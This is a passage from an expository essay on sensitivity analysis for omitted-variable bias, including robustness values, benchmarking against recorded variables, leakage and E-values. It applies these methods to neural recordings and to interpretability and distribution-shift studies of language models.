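The square of r1 is the share of A's variance that C explains. The square of r2 is the partial R² of C with B, the share of the variation left in B after A that C explains. In terms of these shares,

```
bias = √( share of B × share of A / (1 − share of A) ) × sd(B left over) / sd(A)
```

In the three-unit network, C explains 64 per cent of A's variance. A leaves 0.51 of B's variance unexplained, and C accounts for 0.09 of that, or 17.6 per cent. The formula gives

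```
bias = √(0.176 × 0.64 / 0.36) × √0.51 / 1 = 0.56 × 0.714 = 0.40
```

as before. The researcher can read the standard deviations from the regression and has to guess only the two shares. If the regression includes other recorded units, every quantity refers to what remains after removing what those units explain. The shares can also describe many hidden units together, even if they act nonlinearly, in which case the formula gives the largest bias they could cause.

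The two shares don't matter equally, because the share of B can't exceed 1 while the factor for A has no upper limit. That factor is 1 if the hidden unit explains half of A's variance and 99 if it explains 99 per cent.

### The robustness value

To summarise these results in one number, Cinelli and Hazlett consider a hidden variable that explains the same share of A as of what A leaves unexplained in B. The robustness value is the share at which the bias equals the whole estimate. The estimate can be written as *f* × sd(B left over) / sd(A), where *f* is the t-statistic of A's slope (the slope divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of fitted weights. Setting the bias equal to the estimate gives

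```
RV² / (1 − RV) = f²,   so   RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)
```

In the three-unit network, A explains 49 per cent of B's variance, so *f*² is 0.49 / 0.51 = 0.96 and the robustness value is 61 per cent. A hidden variable that explains less than 61 per cent of both could not reduce the slope of 0.7 to zero, but one that explains more of both could if it pushes A and B in the same direction.

C explains 64 per cent of A, which is above the threshold, but only 17.6 per cent of what is left in B, which is below it. The researcher therefore has to go back to the formula. A hidden unit that explains 64 per cent of A would need to explain 54 per cent of the rest of B to remove the effect, three times what C does. C therefore cannot overturn the conclusion that A excites B, which is true, but the estimate is still more than twice the real effect. A researcher who cares about the size of the effect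 should also ask how strong a hidden unit would have to be to change it. A weaker one is enough, since explaining 38 per cent of both A and the rest of B would halve the slope.

Suppose a researcher has estimated the influence of one neuron on another with a t-statistic of 5 and 400 degrees of freedom. Then *f* is 5 / 20 = 0.25 and the robustness value is 22 per cent. Hidden units that explained 14 per cent of the remaining variance in both neurons would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. In the extreme case, where they explain all the remaining variance in the second neuron, they would need to explain only 6 per cent of that in the first to remove the estimated effect. A cortical neuron has thousands of unrecorded inputs, so 22 per cent doesn't seem like much.

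Like the bias itself, the robustness value doesn't depend on the amount of data. A t-statistic of 50 with 40,000 degrees of freedom gives the same *f* and the same 22 per cent. Neural recordings often contain many time windows, so tiny effects easily pass significance tests. With a million independent windows, a t-statistic of 5 corresponds to a robustness value of half a per cent, so very weak hidden inputs could produce the apparent connection.

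### Comparing hidden units with recorded ones

The formula can't show whether a hidden variable could explain 22 per cent of both neurons, because that depends on the brain. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) calls the choice of plausible strengths the main difficulty of sensitivity analysis. Researchers usually rely on benchmarking, arguing that no hidden variable is stronger than some recorded one, or more than *k* times as strong.

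Researchers used to do this informally, by comparing the hypothetical confounder with the recorded variable's ordinary regression statistics. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this can mislead, because the confounder distorts those statistics too. Suppose the three-unit network also has a recorded unit G, which excites A with weight 0.3 and B with weight 0.2. With C hidden, a regression of B on A and G gives A a weight of 0.74 and G a weight of only 0.07. The regression overstates A's weight and attributes part of G's effect to A, so G looks less important than it is.

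Cinelli and Hazlett's corrected version sets the hidden variable's strength at *k* times G's in explaining both A and B, and takes the distortion into account when it calculates the largest possible bias. For this network it gives

| *k* | Assumed share of A | Largest bias | Smallest effect of A on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
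| 5 | 49% | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The true effect is 0.30 and the real bias is 0.44. The calculation is correct, but C explains about 7 times as much of A as G does and 11 times as much of what A leaves unexplained in B. A researcher who used G as the benchmark would be wrong even after allowing for a confounder five times as strong as G.

In *Benchmarking the Unobserved*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Popdonchev (2026) tested how this failure happens by simulating data with five recorded variables and one hidden one, then comparing the reported bound with the true bias. The bound used the strongest recorded variable with *k* = 1. When all five recorded variables were equally strong, the bound contained the true bias almost every time until the hidden variable approached their strength, and then failed abruptly. With one dominant recorded variable, the bound failed later,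 at a hidden-variable strength of 1.43 instead of 0.94 on the same scale. The hidden variable was the same in both cases, so the result looked safer only because the researcher happened to have recorded a strong variable.

As the hidden variable grew stronger, the robustness value, the t-statistic and the other usual summary statistics all rose, because confounding inflated the estimate they are based on, so the result looked more robust. The same happens in the three-unit network, where the robustness value is 61 per cent with C biasing the slope but would be 27 per cent if C didn't exist and A still drove B with weight 0.3. Popdonchev concludes that the statistics show robustness only when the benchmark is justified, and that the recorded data alone can't show whether it is. He recommends that researchers explain why the hidden variable should resemble the chosen benchmark and report results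 for several values of *k*, such as 1, 2, 3 and 5, though the table shows that the right multiplier can lie outside that range.

Popdonchev's simulations favoured benchmarking in one respect, because the recorded variables were independent. Neurons usually aren't independent, and he names correlated variables as the most important case he left open.

### Are recorded units a fair guide?

*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that a benchmark limits the hidden variable only under a strong assumption, roughly that the recorded and hidden variables are interchangeable. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) adds that benchmarking can't rule out confounding. For neurons, assuming interchangeability would be reasonable if the researcher had recorded a random sample of everything that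 drives A. Electrodes don't provide such a sample, and the recording may miss a whole region that sends signals to both A and B.

Even a random sample would be a poor guide to the hidden units as a group. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 independent inputs, each of which explains 0.1 per cent of its variance, and the researcher records 50 of them. The recorded inputs together explain 5 per cent of the variance and the hidden ones 95 per cent, so *k* should be 19, not the 1 that comparing individual inputs would suggest. The resulting bias depends on whether the hidden inputs vary together. If they are independent and their effects have random signs, most of their biases cancel. If they rise and fall together, as neighbouring neurons in visual cortex do, they can act like a single strong confounder.

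Some experiments offer a better benchmark. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* proposes that researchers compare confounding after a treatment with the confounding visible before it. In an optogenetic experiment, researchers can use the moment before the light pulse, when any apparent effect of the light must be an error. An analyst of a language model can do better still by measuring a random sample of the omitted components to see how much they explain. The analyst can also calculate, instead of guessing, how much of the outcome an SAE's reconstruction error explains.

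A researcher may also record a stand-in for the hidden unit, such as the summed activity of neighbouring neurons. Dalal and colleagues show that adjusting for an imperfect stand-in can leave a conclusion more fragile than the robustness value suggests. Their two invented studies have nearly equal robustness values, 0.833 and 0.838, but the treatment follows the stand-in much more closely in one of them. If the stand-in is the hidden variable plus noise, and is related to A only through the hidden variable, then

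```
remaining bias = (hidden variable's effect on B) × (variance of the noise)
                 × (slope of A on the stand-in) / (variance of A left over)
```

where "left over" now means after predicting A from the stand-in. In the three-unit network, a stand-in made of C plus noise of variance 1 leaves a bias of 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 / 0.68 = 0.29, which is still most of the original 0.40. If C drove A with weight 0.4 instead of 0.8, the remaining bias would be 0.11. The last line of the formula contains only measurable quantities, so a researcher can use it to compare recordings. Dalal and colleagues did this with American health surveys. Smoking was much more closely tied to poverty in 2015–16 than in 1971–74, so they argue that estimates of its effect on lung cancer from recent data are more sensitive to hidden social differences. For neurons the formula is only a rough guide, because neighbours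 may drive A directly.

### Neurons that don't respond in straight lines

Cinelli and Hazlett's method applies to linear regression, which fits spiking neurons poorly. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended it to effects estimated with flexible machine-learning models. When A's effect is linear but everything else may act in complicated ways, the bound has almost the same form:

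```
largest bias = S × √(share of B) × √(share of A / (1 − share of A))
```

S can be calculated from the recorded data. The shares now include everything the hidden variables could explain through nonlinear effects and interactions, such as when one input matters only if another is active. A version for fully flexible models replaces the share of A with a related quantity that depends on the effect under study.

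Their main example is the effect of access to an American retirement savings plan on household wealth. The estimate is $9,051 and S is about $118,000. If hidden variables explain 4 per cent of the remaining variation in wealth and 3 per cent of the variation in access, the bias can't exceed $4,153, so the effect lies between $4,898 and $13,204.

These limits assume the worst case, in which what the hidden variables add to A is perfectly correlated with what they add to B. Chernozhukov and colleagues multiply the largest possible bias by this correlation, here called the alignment, to get the actual bias. A single hidden unit in a linear network has an alignment of 1 or −1, so the limit for C equals the true bias, 0.40. With several hidden units, the alignment can be much closer to 0. In the earlier network with the second hidden unit E, which excites A and inhibits B, the largest possible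 bias for hidden units that strong is 1.36, but the actual bias is 0.2, so the alignment is about 0.15.

Recorded variables may not indicate what alignment to assume for a brain, although the partial cancellation of excitation and inhibition could suggest a low value. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) left out each recorded variable in turn to see what kind of confounder it would have been. Few were strongly related to both treatment and outcome. Device usage time had an alignment of 0.10 for one outcome and −0.84 for another.

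### Sign changes and grouped data

A neuroscientist often cares more about whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory than about its exact strength. In *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, Masten and Poirier (2023) show that reversing an estimate's sign can take a weaker hidden influence than reducing it to exactly zero. They examined Oster's delta, a measure popular in economics that compares selection on unrecorded variables with selection on recorded ones. Researchers usually report the delta for an effect of zero and regard values above 1 as reassuring. In data on social clubs and the rise of the Nazi party, delta had to reach −32 for an effect of exactly zero to fit the data, but a negative effect fitted at 0.586.

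The difference arises because fixing delta at an exact value can make the estimated effect jump past zero. Masten and Poirier prove that the two thresholds are equal if the assumption is a limit on the hidden influence and the possible effects form an unbroken range that widens as the limit rises. Limits on the shares of variance meet these conditions, so the robustness value of 61 per cent is also the point at which A could start to inhibit B. For an effect of −0.1 to be possible, a hidden unit would have to explain 66 per cent of both.

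Recordings often contain many measurements taken under one condition. For example, an animal's state may stay constant throughout a trial while the researcher counts spikes in hundreds of short windows. A hidden variable can then bias the estimated effect of that state only through differences between trials, because the state doesn't vary within them. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, shows that the usual robustness value is too low in such cases, because its calculation includes variation that no relevant confounder could explain. The correction is to divide *f* by the square root of the share of unexplained variance that lies between groups (here, trials).

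Strezhnev reanalysed a study of how a county's exposure to rising sea levels affects its residents' views on climate policy. Only 32 per cent of the unexplained variation was between counties, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 per cent. He also recommends adding the group averages of recorded variables to the regression, so that any benchmark compares only differences between groups.

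### Varying the leak and the hidden bias together

None of these methods covers leakage. Suppose again that the instrument measuring B picks up 20 per cent of A's signal, which raises the slope from 0.7 to 0.9. The leaked signal is a copy of A, so it explains none of the variation in B that A leaves unexplained, and a partial R² can't detect it. The leakage also raises the robustness value from 61 to 70 per cent, which makes the conclusion look safer.

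The researcher can include leakage by treating it as a second unknown. For a leak from A into B's measurement,

```
effect of A on B = 0.9 − assumed leak − assumed hidden bias
```

The table applies this to a range of assumptions. The last column gives the robustness value of whatever slope remains after subtracting the leak.

| Assumed leak | Effect, no hidden bias | Hidden bias 0.2 | Hidden bias 0.4 | Hidden bias 0.7 | Robustness value |
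|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 42% |

The effect vanishes wherever the leak and the hidden bias add up to 0.9. The true combination, a leak of 0.2 and a hidden bias of 0.4, gives an effect of 0.3, but the recordings of A and B can't distinguish it from the others. The researcher needs outside information, and leaks are usually easier to measure than hidden units. If a separate test shows that the leak is between 0.1 and 0.3, only a hidden bias between 0.6 and 0.8 could remove the effect. A leak of 0.5 would be a serious problem, because a hidden bias no larger than C's would remove the rest of the effect.

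The simple sum works only for a leak from A into B's measurement. A 20 per cent leak from B into A's measurement lowers the slope slightly, so subtracting the leak from the slope would make the error worse. The robustness value still rises to 70 per cent, because it depends on the correlation between the two measurements, which is the same whichever way the signal leaks. A leak from a hidden unit belongs in the hidden-bias columns, since the omitted-variable formula already covers it.

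A researcher can calculate the leak between two features of a language model from the cosine between their directions, so the sensitivity analysis doesn't have to vary it. Unidentified features can still leak into both readings, and the analysis has to treat their contribution as unknown.

### Few applications to network units

These tools need little more than ordinary regression output, but almost no one seems to have published a robustness value for a neuron, an attention head or an SAE latent. The closest work varies the influence of hidden units in simulations. *Maximum Caliber Infers Effective Coupling and Response from Spiking Networks* (2024) simulated five neurons, recorded three and varied how strongly the other two, one excitatory and one inhibitory, were connected to them. The inferred wiring stayed correct within a range of connection strengths. In a real recording, we don't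 know the true wiring or whether the hidden neurons' connection strengths fall within that range.

*How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) adds an unrecorded variable to simulations of batch effects, which are differences between groups of measurements caused by how or where researchers made them. It treats the potential impact of hidden variables as something to estimate. Its examples concern variables such as anatomy and biomarkers, so its hidden variables describe people or measurements rather than units in a network.

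For language models, the closest example is *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which studies the superficial cues that influence how a model compares two things. It reports E-values, the counterpart of the robustness value for ratios of probabilities. If a cue multiplies the probability of an answer by R, then

```
E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))
```

and a hidden variable would have to be associated with both the cue and the answer by at least this ratio to explain the effect away. The highest value was 3.28, for the order of the options in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, which corresponds to a cue that makes an answer about 1.9 times as likely. The values for how well known the two things are, and for how often they appear together with other words, were between about 1.1 and 1.6. These correspond to increases of 1 to 16 per cent, which a weak hidden variable could produce.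 The cues are properties of the text, so the analysis doesn't show which parts of the model respond to them.

### An audit of interpretability papers

Many interpretability researchers would answer that they intervene on units and so have no need of methods designed for passive recordings. Intervening does remove the bias from hidden confounders, but the conclusions still depend on assumptions, for example that a patch hasn't activated a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers test or even state such assumptions. They chose ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and causal models of networks:

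- None had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them.
- None included a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false.
- Three included a partial sensitivity analysis.
- Five treated a performance measure, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces, as support for a causal claim without separating the two. Three more did so with caveats.

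Two of the three papers with a partial sensitivity analysis were critiques of interpretability methods, including Makelov, Lange and Nanda's study of misleading patches. The audit's category is also broad, covering any examination of how conclusions change when an assumption fails. That is a much weaker requirement than calculating how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusions.

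Lin and Liu acknowledge that their audit of ten hand-picked papers, coded by one person, can't show how common the problem is. They extended it to 30 papers with two coders, who read only titles, abstracts and publication details. The coders found that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but this is weak evidence because an abstract would rarely mention one. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The smaller audit is more informative because it used the papers' main text.

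Formal sensitivity analysis is also rare in other fields. Cinelli and Hazlett looked at quantitative papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017. Of the 64 that clearly described a strategy for identifying causes without a randomised experiment, four used a formal sensitivity analysis.

Lin and Liu propose that any paper that makes a causal claim should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
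2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what evidence would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

They anticipate the objection that authors would fill such sections with standard phrases, and leave reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. The fourth requirement is the most useful, but authors can meet it without giving any numbers. Readers need to know how large other pathways would have to be to change the conclusion, so admitting that such pathways may exist does little for them.

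An attribution graph could include such a number. In the invented graph with a large error node, the hidden activity would have to rise from 3 to 8 to cancel the effect of removing latent P. The claim that P raises the output therefore holds unless removing P nearly triples the hidden activity.

### Information missing from a language model's representation

A newer method applies the omitted-variable bound to a different claim, that a language model will do as well on new text as on the text used to test it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, consider a researcher who has labelled examples from one source and only unlabelled text from another. The standard approach gives more weight to the labelled examples that resemble the new text, and often also predicts the model's errors. Like the test that reweights a neuron's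 input states, it can use only measured variables, in this case the numerical representation of the text. Information that the representation loses, or that was never in the text, such as who wrote it, can differ between the two sources without anyone noticing.

With the strength of the omitted information left open, the worst case is

```
worst-case error = estimated error + (strength of omitted information) × σ × ν
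```

Here σ measures how badly the representation predicts the model's errors, and ν measures how uneven the weights are. The researcher can estimate both. The strength is the product of the alignment and the two factors from Chernozhukov and colleagues, one for the outcome and one for the difference between the sources. For example, if the estimated error rate is 20 per cent, σ = 0.4, ν = 1.2 and the strength is 0.1, the error rate on the new text could be as high as 24.8 per cent.

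Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using a set of school competition problems called MATH that the model had probably seen in training. The new text was MATH-Perturb, which has two altered versions of those problems. One changes only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning needed. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both. The researchers knew the true results, so they could raise the strength until the worst case matched them. The required strength was much larger for the version with different reasoning.

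Lin and colleagues repeated the calculation with several ways of representing the problems. GPT-4.1's own representation needed the least omitted information to explain the gap on the harder version, apparently because it reflected the changes to the problems. Simpler representations barely distinguished the altered problems from the originals. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comparison can show, without a special test, whether a model has learned a concept. That seems optimistic, because the inferred strength of the omitted information also includes every other source of error in the estimate, such as errors in σ and ν. For one of the simpler representations, the estimate of ν² was a large negative number, although ν² is an average of squares and cannot be negative. They took this as a possible sign that the two sets of problems barely overlap in that representation.

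The bound can also serve as a training objective, so that a model minimises its worst-case error instead of its estimated error. On sentences rated for positive or negative feeling, where the writer's intention was partly hidden, this improved results on the new text most when the assumed strength of the hidden influence was about 0.8. On hate speech from two social media sites, the best value was about 0.06. Larger values made results worse in both cases, so assuming a very strong hidden influence isn't a safe default. To choose a plausible strength, Lin and colleagues compared their simple representation with a richer one and measured what the simple one missed. For large models with no richer representation available, they suggest dropping some known features and measuring the damage. This form of benchmarking assumes that the uncaptured information resembles the features that were dropped.
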